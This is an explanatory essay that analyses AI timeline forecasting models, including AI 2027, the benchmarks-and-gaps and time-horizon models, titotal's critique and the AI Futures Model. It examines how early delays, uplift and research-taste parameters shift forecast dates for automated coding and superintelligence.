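When g is 0.75, coding automation arrives 5.0 months late and superintelligence 6.2 months late. Most of the delay to superintelligence builds up before AI has automated coding, because the company spends 80% of the time in that period, even though it covers only 29% of the distance to superintelligence. The rest comes from takeoff, which lengthens from 3.7 months to 4.9.

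Without feedback, the same drop in g delays the two milestones by 10 and 34 months. Feedback therefore reduces the delay from a slower base rate. The time to each milestone grows by a third with or without feedback, but that time is much shorter with feedback.

The gap between the two companies' milestones is still only five or six months, but comparing their speeds on a single date can make the delay look as if it is compounding. In month 14.9, the company in the original case has just automated coding and is progressing at five times the unaided speed. The company with the slower base rate hasn't automated coding yet, and AI is speeding up its research only 2.5 times. Because its base rate is 0.75 of the original, its overall speed is about 1.9 times the original unaided speed, or 37.5% of the other company's. On that date, the 25% slowdown could look like a 62.5% one.

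#### Weaker feedback

Halving k means each gain in capability speeds up research less. When coding becomes fully automatic, AI progress is 2.2 times as fast instead of five times, and at superintelligence it is 16 times as fast instead of 250. As a result, takeoff lasts more than fourteen months instead of less than four.

Weaker feedback causes little delay at first. At E = 5 the delay is 0.3 months, or about nine days, compared with a month and a half for the slower base rate. Coding becomes automatic less than a month apart in the two cases, in months 20.6 and 19.9, so that date alone is not enough to tell them apart. Superintelligence then arrives ten months later with weaker feedback than with the slower base rate.

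*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post explaining a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes the same asymmetry for speedups. In a gradual takeoff, AI help makes the early stages slightly shorter than expected and the late stages much shorter. The post gives the example of an early coding tool that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. If the tool turned out to do only 0.5%, nobody would notice the difference in release dates. The same error would be very noticeable for an AI that was supposed to do nearly all of the work.

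The effects also multiply. If k is halved and g is 0.75, automated coding is 12.6 months late and superintelligence is 28 months late, which is more than the sum of the two separate delays of 6.2 and 16.4 months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary from November 2026, says that small changes in acceleration can lead to very different dates. It advises people to have plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

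### How the constant-pace rule can mislead

Suppose someone measures progress in the example at E = 5, calculates a pace ratio and uses it to predict superintelligence.

| Cause of the delay | Pace ratio at E = 5 | Predicted month of superintelligence | Actual month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off setback of 3 months | 0.59 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Base rate of 0.75 | 0.75 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Feedback half as strong | 0.94 | 19.8 | 34.9 |

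The rule puts the three cases in the wrong order. The case with the worst early grade reaches superintelligence first, and the case that looks almost on schedule reaches it last. The cause of a lag therefore matters more than its size, at least when the lag lasts only months.

The February 2026 grade of 65% averages measurements that bear on different parts of the equation. Compute, which was mostly on pace, is evidence about g. Uplift, which scored 17%, is evidence about m. If progress is slow because AI helps less with research than AI 2027 predicted, dividing all the scenario's remaining time by 0.65 treats weak feedback as a slow base rate, and the resulting dates could be too early or too late.

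These dates are probably too late if Kokotajlo was right that uplift had only started lower than expected. That resembles the case where AI gives no help until E = 5 and then improves along the same curve. The delay in that case levels off at five months, because the company loses at most the time it spends working unaided. If uplift is also rising more slowly than expected, the case with half the feedback is the better comparison, and superintelligence arrives more than a year late. At E = 5 the delays in these two cases are 0.6 and 0.3 months, and no grading of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart.

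The change in the pace ratio over time is a little more informative. After a one-off setback the ratio rises, because the same three months are a smaller share of a longer period. In the example it rises from 0.59 to 0.83 at automated coding and 0.86 at superintelligence. With weak feedback it falls from 0.94 to 0.72 and then 0.53. The group's estimate for the real world rose between February and August 2026, which looks more like recovery from a slow start than like weak feedback. But the group also changed which predictions it graded, and that change could easily hide a small early fall in the ratio.

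A more direct approach is to estimate k itself by measuring how much more AI speeds up research each time it becomes more capable. Lifland and colleagues did something close to this in November 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and concluded that each additional point had recently been increasing uplift by a larger factor than before, which corresponds to a rising k in the example. They extrapolated this trend in a straight line to predict when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

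The forecast date for SAR depended on what had happened over the previous year. If workers' own reports of how much AI helped them were accurate, SAR would come in December 2027. If there had been no meaningful automation a year earlier, and the whole speed-up had happened since then, it would come in July 2027. The later start leads to an earlier date because AI must have become useful more quickly to reach the same level in less time. A forecaster who learned that AI had been less helpful in 2025 than people thought, but was just as helpful now, should therefore expect the later milestones sooner.

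All of this assumes the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress. In the example, any positive value of k eventually leads to runaway growth because discoveries never become harder to make. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam disputes this for the real world. He estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to keep improving very quickly, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. If he is right about the loop, the case without feedback is closer to the truth, and a base rate of 0.75 could delay superintelligence by years instead of months.

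## How sensitive were the original April 2025 models to early progress?

In the forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside AI 2027, progress can accelerate for two reasons. AI speeds up research, and time horizons may grow faster and faster even without AI help, because an AI that can handle a one-month project may need to learn little more to handle a two-month one. With this second kind of acceleration, the model can give nearly the same date for a superhuman coder (SC) whether early progress is slow or fast.

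### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of the two models extends METR's trend in time horizons. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic guessed that an SC would need a time horizon of about six working weeks, which is ten doublings longer. Lifland guessed ten working years, or just over sixteen doublings. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people whose times it used as the human baseline weren't the best in their fields.

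Lifland and Jurkovic both expected the time horizon to double every 4.5 months at first. METR's data showed a doubling time of seven months since 2019, but only 3.5 months since the start of 2024. If the rate stays at 4.5 months, the time horizon reaches the superhuman coder level after 45 months by Jurkovic's threshold and 73 by Lifland's. Lifland gave a 45% probability to this exponential case and 45% to a superexponential case, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to a case where doublings get slower.

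The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. It also shortens the wait because AI helps with research. In Lifland's version, this help makes algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by SC, compared with 5.5 times by SC in Jurkovic's. Progress accelerates even in the "exponential" case once this help is included.

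### Counting the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts when an AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters thought the best human could score about that much with eight hours per problem. The AI then has to close a series of gaps between these problems and real work at an AI company. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

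| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
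| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The median for the whole distance is somewhat longer than these sums, because a gap can turn out several years longer than expected but only a few months shorter. AI help then shortens the calendar time.

The professional forecasters at FutureSearch were more pessimistic about almost everything except the time horizon. One reason was that RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time. AI agents checked 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real projects have no such score, and the people who commission them disagree and change their minds. FutureSearch also thought companies might have to generate artificial training data for work on very large codebases, which could be very hard.

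The models gave these median dates for SC:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | 2027 | no forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's overall forecast is more than a year later than his preferred model's because he allowed for factors the model leaves out, such as geopolitics and the economy. FutureSearch added about a year for similar reasons. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, its account of the forecast, mentions government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and setbacks at the leading companies, and says these companies aren't putting all their effort into building an SC.

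In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, an early delay pushes back the superhuman coder (SC) by about as much. If an AI reaches 1.5 on RE-Bench six months late, it starts on the gaps six months late, and SC arrives six months late. The delay grows only if it pushes work into the slowdown that the model assumes from about 2028. Lifland's median of December 2028 is close enough to that slowdown that a six-month delay could become somewhat longer.

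### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential case drew the most criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) pointed out that its time horizon becomes infinite on a date that does not depend on its starting value. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on Substack, had read the model's code as well as its description.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

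T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds T / a. Lifland and Jurkovic's central values are T = 4.5 and a = 0.1, so the limit is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, before any speed-up from AI help.

| Doublings | Time horizon (working time) | Length of that doubling, in months | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
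| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 3.0 | 18.4 |
| 10 | about 6 weeks | 1.7 | 29.3 |
| 16 | about 8 years | 0.9 | 36.7 |
| 20 | about 130 years | 0.6 | 39.5 |
| 30 | about 134,000 years | 0.2 | 43.1 |

If AI had started with a time horizon of 7.5 minutes instead of 15, it would have needed one more doubling. In the exponential case, this takes 4.5 months, like every other doubling. In the superexponential case, the extra doubling comes at the end of the series, when doublings are short, so it delays SC by only 1.6 months with Jurkovic's threshold and 0.8 months with Lifland's.

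titotal described a more extreme test by a Reddit user, who ran the model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. This is 60 billion times shorter than the real one, so it adds almost 36 doublings. By the formula, they delay Lifland's threshold by about eight months. In the Reddit user's run, the most likely date for SC was still the middle of 2026.

However, the median in that run was 2035. In the exponential case, the forecast date shifts fully with the starting point, and an additional 36 doublings take more than thirteen years without AI help. titotal's criticism is therefore right about the superexponential case and the most likely year, but the forecast as a whole was more sensitive to the starting point.

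An infinite time horizon isn't necessarily a mistake in a curve that only has to be accurate up to SC. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned the argument that a sufficiently general AI could handle a task of any length, but they doubted it because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person would. If AIs always fail slightly more often on longer tasks, the time horizon stays finite.

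titotal's more damaging point is that the data couldn't identify the right curve. titotal fitted METR's measurements with the superexponential formula and with another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the data about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. A set of six curves, all of which titotal considered defensible if one accepted some excuse for ignoring part of the data, gave dates for SC that ranged from 2026 to never.

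Benchmarks and gaps had a different weakness. The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026, but titotal found that the simulation never used this result. It used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, with an 80% interval from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. A slow year on RE-Bench could therefore change the output only if a forecaster changed those dates.

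### What the authors changed

Lifland replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They gave titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, agreed that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, and conceded the error in their widely shared graph. They still thought forecasters should adjust their estimates for factors the data can't capture. On RE-Bench, for instance, Lifland saw no point in fitting a curve that levelled off at 0.5 when METR's own solutions scored 1.

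Lifland also defended the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal had argued nearly the opposite. An amateur with tutorials can finish a one-week job, while a one-year job takes years of experience, and an AI has far fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from. Both arguments rest mostly on intuition. If Lifland is right only about very long tasks, doubling times shouldn't start to shrink when tasks are only 15 minutes long.

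Lifland had already revised the model along these lines in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. In the revised version, the doublings start to shrink immediately in only about a quarter of simulations, and in most of the others they start later, once the time horizon passes some threshold. This change delayed the median of the time-horizon model by five months, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research delayed it by another thirteen. With several smaller changes, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030.

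One error remained in how the models calculated AI's effect on the speed of algorithmic progress. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at SC. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress at that point ran at about twice the unaided speed instead of 1.4 times. titotal had noticed that the original formula, run backwards to 2022, gave a speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down, whereas the corrected formula can't fall below 1.

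The mistake had made the SC forecast about nine months too early. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives a time-horizon median of November 2029 with Lifland's settings after all the corrections, more than two years later than the original. Correcting the mistake also makes the forecast more sensitive to a slow pace, because weaker AI help leaves more months of work for a slow pace to lengthen. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one that assumes even less AI help before coding is fully automated.

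These changes came from better modeling, not from slow AI progress in 2025. The resulting two-year change in the median is much larger than the three-month lag the group later found for that year.

### How the model could hide a slow 2025

If time horizons follow the superexponential curve at 65% of the expected speed for the first nine months, the time horizon at the end of 2025 is 37 minutes instead of 65 minutes. This calculation leaves out AI help for simplicity. There may have been no such slowdown in reality, because METR's measurements were slightly ahead of the group's corrected curve.

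A forecaster who sees 37 minutes can update the model in several ways. The table uses Lifland's threshold of ten working years, which the original curve reaches after 36.9 months.

| How the forecaster treats the lag | Months until the threshold | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the lower time horizon but keeps the doubling time expected for that date | 37.6 | 0.7 |
| Continues along the old curve from 37 minutes | 40.1 | 3.2 |
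| Assumes that all doublings will keep taking longer than expected | 56.8 | 19.9 |

The same measurement implies a delay to SC of three weeks or twenty months, depending on the row. In the first row, a slow 2025 has almost no effect because the doubling time keeps shrinking on schedule even though AI has fallen behind. The next doubling takes 3.6 months, as originally projected for that date, and the time horizon still becomes infinite after 45 months.

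That treatment is hard to justify with Lifland and Jurkovic's own argument. They expected doublings to get shorter because long tasks have a lot in common. If so, the speed of doubling should depend on the length of tasks an AI can do rather than the date, and an AI with a time horizon of 37 minutes should stay three months behind. Lifland similarly said in his May notes that anyone who greatly reduces the starting time horizon should also think it less likely that growth is already superexponential.

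His revised model partly fixes the problem. If doubling times start to shrink only when the time horizon reaches eight hours, an AI that is one doubling behind before then reaches eight hours 4.5 months late and stays that far behind.

The last row uses the constant-pace rule again. The first doubling takes 6.9 months instead of 4.5, so the time horizon becomes infinite in month 69 rather than month 45. The model is therefore very sensitive to the doubling time, though the starting point hardly affects it. Nine months of measurements can give a fairly good estimate of how long a task AI can do now, but only a rough one of how fast that length is doubling.

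A slow year should also make a forecaster doubt the superexponential case, but the model doesn't lower that case's probability automatically, because forecasters set it by hand. Without AI help, Lifland's threshold arrives after 37 months in the superexponential case and 73 months in the exponential one. He said the revised models gave SC a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but that someone who firmly rejected the superexponential case should put the chance much lower, though still above 10%.

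### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

For the steps after SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the time that humans alone would need by the speed-up from AI, which rises from one milestone to the next. If the speed-up grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ over a step, and humans alone would need D months for that step, it takes

D × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

months with AI help. Humans would need 48 months to get from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), unless the first SC already is one. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25, so the step takes 48 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 4.8 months. The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and the last is artificial superintelligence (ASI).

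| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up | Months with AI help, by the formula | Median in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 0.16 years |

The simulated median for the first step is a little shorter because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR. They pointed out that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI.

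The formula gives 10.3 months for the three steps together, and none of its inputs is a date. If SC arrives six months late and the speed-ups and human-only times stay the same, superintelligence also arrives six months late, in July 2028 instead of January. The simulation's median takeoff is longer because some of its runs are extremely slow, but its date for superintelligence would also be six months later.

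The speed-ups are rough guesses, though. For the SAR's speed-up of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied the effects of all the ways it might help. This gave 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods, based largely on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24. If every speed-up in the table were half as large, takeoff would last almost 21 months. If the SC were also six months late, superintelligence would arrive more than 16 months late. FutureSearch also gave longer estimates, of 0.55 years from SC to SAR and a year from SAR to SIAR.

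The human-only times depend on how quickly research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all past research improves an AI's research skill by the same factor. They counted about ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, up to the point where AI matches a company's median researcher, and guessed that humans would need another five to reach SAR, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The jump from SAR to SIAR is twice as big, so the total must be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, which takes it from 15 years to about 34 and gives the 19 years.

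If humans needed ten years instead of five to reach SAR, the total would have to double for that step and then double twice more for SIAR, from 20 years to 80, so getting from SAR to SIAR would take humans 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula for the last step would then give 560 years instead of 80 (the 95 in the table is the median of many simulations). With the same speed-ups from AI, getting from SAR to ASI would take 23 months instead of five. The returns to research in this slower case are close to Tom Davidson's best guess in 2022, so the case isn't extreme.

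A one-off setback before SC doesn't change these numbers. But if SC is late because every improvement takes more research than expected, the human-only times are probably too short as well, and the later steps could be delayed by much more than SC was. Takeoff could also be shorter if SC is late. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most obstacles to building an SAR in 2027 would also be obstacles to building an SC, so a company that took an extra year to overcome them for coding might already have done much of the work needed for an SAR.

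## How does the AI Futures Model carry a delay forward?

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the April 2025 models in December 2025, simulates the path to a superhuman coder (SC) and the takeoff after it in one run. The effect of an early delay now depends on which input caused it. Some inputs only move the start of takeoff, while others also make takeoff longer.

### How the model works

The model measures AI capability by effective compute, E. This is the training computation a company would need to match a given AI if it used present-day training methods:

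E = C × S

C is the computing power that goes into training and S is the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles both, E quadruples. The forecasters enter C by hand for each year. S comes from research, and most of the model is about how fast that research goes. Thomas Kwa summarised the equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). His later METR piece, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), presents a simplified version with 8 parameters instead of 33.

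In the first stage, AI automates coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Different kinds of task substitute poorly for one another, so the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. In Kwa's version, if AI does a share f of the work instantly, the staff get 1/(1 − f) times as much done, or twice as much when f is 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. His f never quite reaches 100%, but in the full model the curve levels off at 105%, a number Kwa found somewhat arbitrary, so AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability.

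The extra coding speeds up research much less than one might expect from these numbers. Many coders working in parallel are less useful than a few very fast ones, so the model takes roughly the square root of the increase in labour. For example, it treats 100 times as much coding labour as coders who are 10 times as fast. Research also requires computing power for experiments, so even unlimited coding labour would speed it up only by a finite factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201.

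In the second stage, AI automates research taste. The model defines research effort as the rate of experiments multiplied by the taste of the people or AIs who choose them. A median researcher has a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each of their experiments is worth 3.7 times as much as a median researcher's. AI replaces the researchers it can outdo, starting with the worst, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which in this model has to match the best human researcher but no longer needs 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers.

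In the third stage AI does all the research. The equation for software is the same throughout:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

The parameter β controls how much harder improvements become to find. If β were 0, constant effort would improve the software by the same percentage every month, but with a positive β, effort has to keep growing to sustain that percentage. Better software raises E, which improves AI's coding and taste, and these improvements raise research effort again.

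In this loop, only computing power and the human workforce depend on the date. Everything else depends on E, so a one-off setback delays every later point by about the same amount.

### Why the new dates were three to five years later

With Lifland's median parameters, the old time-horizon model gave SC in January 2027 if doublings of the time horizon get easier, and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger difference, of about five years:

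| What changed | Later by about |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Diminishing returns explain part of the first row. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast from then on. In the new equation, the extra speed wears off. With the β of 0.315 used in the December calculations, a permanent doubling of effort eventually makes software 2^(1/β), or about 9, times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the advantage then stops growing. If software efficiency is otherwise growing fivefold a year, the rate Kwa assumes for January 2026, that is a lead of about 16 months, whereas in the old model the company's lead would have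 kept growing by a year every year.

The equation also limits the delay when AI helps less than expected. Without feedback, a company whose research effort is permanently half of what the forecasters assumed falls about 16 months behind and then stays there.

The rest of the first row comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps between now and SC. About half of this reduction comes from fixing a coding error in the old model that overstated AI's help at intermediate levels. The other half comes from replacing a formula that the group now considers too optimistic. With one forecaster's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1 at the end of 2025.

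Slow progress accounts for very little of the five years. The group attributed 0.6 years to time horizons at 80% success, which had grown more slowly than the old median parameters implied. Even that figure is uncertain, because it ignores Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success, and because the February 2026 grading, which used a different simulated curve, found time horizons slightly ahead. The other four years or so would have appeared even if 2025 had gone exactly as the old model predicted, so they can't be used to estimate how much a lag of a few months grows.

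### When takeoff feeds itself

After coding is automated, better coding matters less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. A fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on research taste. To see whether taste alone could keep progress accelerating, suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power and coding stay constant. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of software is proportional to

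S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows unless the company adds computing power.

The same comparison gives b, the ratio between the length of one doubling of research speed and the length of the previous one:

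b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the December median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The April 2025 takeoff model had a b of about 0.7. The table shows how much this difference matters, with time measured in units of the first doubling.

| b | Time for 5 doublings (32 times as fast) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
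| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26.0 |

If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take 13 months with the old ratio and more than eight and a half years with the new one. Simulated takeoffs are faster than this because computing power keeps growing and coding still helps a little. The uncertainty is very large. In the December simulations, b was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%.

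Most of the difference from April 2025 comes from how quickly AI's research taste improves. Nobody had measured this directly, so the forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. In August 2026 Lifland raised his estimates after seeing early results from a then-unpublished research-taste test by P-Zero Research. The AI Futures Project gave the values below. The last column applies the December formula to them with everything else unchanged, so it shows only the effect of taste.

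| Forecaster | Speed at which AI taste improves (model's scale) | Top researcher's taste, relative to the median | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the change | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Lifland's takeoff would still slow down if it were driven only by improvements in research taste, while the other two forecasters' takeoffs would speed up. The forecasters could agree on the grade for every 2025 prediction and on the date of coding automation, and still disagree about whether superintelligence follows in one year or several.

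The estimates also depend on extrapolating far beyond human ability. The model assumes each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor, about 1.5. Kwa pointed out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would then have ideas some 50 times better, and said he had no idea whether this was realistic. One of the forecasters replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, and that a survey, which had 12 respondents, supported the assumption within the human range.

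### Three ways to place the automated coder

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) requires. In December 2025 it used one method to estimate this, based on METR's time horizons. In August 2026 the group added two more, based on coding uplift and revenue, and each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods.

For the time-horizon method, the forecasters convert METR's trend from calendar time to effective compute and extend it to the time horizon they think an AC needs. Lifland set that horizon at 125 years of working time. A commenter thought that 125 years, or even three, was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Another of the forecasters agreed that 125 years was too long and used a lower figure.

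Going from a time horizon of 3 years to one of 125 years takes about 5.4 doublings, or 30 months at the 5.5 months per doubling that the forecasters used in December. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cut the doubling time to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland), which reduces the total to between 22 and 24 months. These estimates assume that doublings don't get easier. If they do, the increase takes much less time. Kwa found that this one assumption could move AC from 2028 to 2049, and he suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle whether it holds.

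In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo used a simple example to defend the idea that doublings get easier. Suppose a person's performance on a task is 2t after t hours, while an AI's is 10 + t. The AI starts ahead but gains less from each hour, and the person overtakes it after 10 hours. If the AI's gain per hour rises from 1 to 1.5, the person needs 20 hours to catch up. At 1.9 the person needs 100 hours, and at 2 the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI's gain per hour therefore makes its time horizon grow faster and faster until it is infinite.

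Kokotajlo was replying to a physicist who objected that no finite system can have an infinite time horizon, and that performance levels off with extra time. Kokotajlo agreed that real performance curves bend, but thought the picture was still right. He also thought it reasonable to keep a plain exponential trend and lower the requirement for AC instead. The model allows both choices, and their effects on the AC date can largely cancel out.

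Until August 2026, the time-horizon method also had a small bias towards early dates. It assumed that people were achieving the current pace of progress without AI, then added AI's contribution on top. This counted some of that contribution twice, and the error grew as AI became more useful to researchers.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue grows exponentially with capability. So far it has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about what the index gains in a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year, so a tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an AC. Tying revenue to capability rather than to the date lets the forecast respond if data centres grow more slowly or AI speeds up research.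 But revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

The group gives the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. The forecasters enter the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the capability level of an AC, so they don't have to guess it. The uplift an AC should have is much clearer than the time horizon it should have, but time horizons are easier to measure, which is their main advantage.

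### The uplift calculation

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simpler version with only three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1). An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. This part has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

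Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

Kwa's equations give a reason to expect (uplift − 1) to grow exponentially. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks AI does, then (uplift − 1) is f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated work to work that still needs people. If f follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, this ratio grows by a constant factor with each doubling of effective compute. Uplift is 2 when AI does 50% of the tasks and 20 when it does 95%.

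| Inputs | Doublings | Months | AC arrives | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21.2 | May 2028 | 0 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 | 5.2 | 26.2 | October 2028 | 5.0 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 32.8 | May 2029 | 11.6 |
| Doubling time is 7.5 months | 4.2 | 31.9 | April 2029 | 10.6 |
| Uplift today is 1.5 and doubling time is 7.5 months | 5.2 | 39.4 | November 2029 | 18.1 |
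| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 24.8 | September 2028 | 3.5 |

A lower starting point delays AC by the same amount however far away AC is. If (uplift − 1) is half as large as Kokotajlo thinks, the delay is one doubling, or five months. A longer doubling time causes more delay the further away AC is. From an uplift of 2, a doubling time 50% longer delays AC by 10.6 months. From an uplift of 10, when only about one doubling remains, the delay would be less than three months.

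If uplift graded poorly in February 2026 only because its starting point was lower, as Kokotajlo argued, AC arrives a few months late rather than more than a year.

The same distinction applies to surveys in which employees estimate their own uplift. At Anthropic these estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which multiplies (uplift − 1) by 12. After correcting for an unusually capable model, the group calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Employees may well exaggerate, but if they always report three times the true value of (uplift − 1), the growth rate is still right, and correcting the starting point moves AC by only eight months at Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. The growth rate is wrong only if the degree of exaggeration changes. Kokotajlo used five months instead of 3.5 partly because researchers he trusts thought growth was slower.

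The full model differs from this sketch in two ways. In its median case, an AC has an uplift of 32, which lengthens the wait, though Kokotajlo considers that figure slightly too high. Its automation curve also levels off at 105%, so uplift grows faster than exponentially as the last human tasks disappear. Adding that curve to Kwa's formula, with Kokotajlo's three inputs, shortens the wait from 21 months to about 18.

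### Which inputs also lengthen takeoff

The time-horizon inputs are supposed to affect only the period before AC, but the commenter who objected to the 125-year requirement noticed that they seemed to affect takeoff too. Going from AC to superintelligence took 2.7 years when each doubling of the time horizon was 10% easier than the last, and over four years when all doublings were equally hard.

One of the model's developers tested whether this was only because AC arrived later. He first made later doublings almost as hard as earlier ones, which gave AC in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Then he reset that input and raised the current doubling time to 9.5 months, which gave December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. It took that long because it started later, when computing power was growing more slowly, and the reason for the delay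 made almost no difference. He added that the AC requirement can also have a small direct effect on takeoff length, because it changes how steeply the automation curve rises.

| Input | Effect on the date of AC | Effect on the length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: doubling time, change in doublings, level needed for AC | large | mostly through the later start |
| Coding uplift: current level and doubling time | large | mostly through the later start |
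| How quickly AI's taste improves | small | very large |
| Gap between median and top researchers | small | large |
| AI's taste when it reaches AC | none | large |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | large | large |
| How much research depends on experiment computing power | moderate to large | large |

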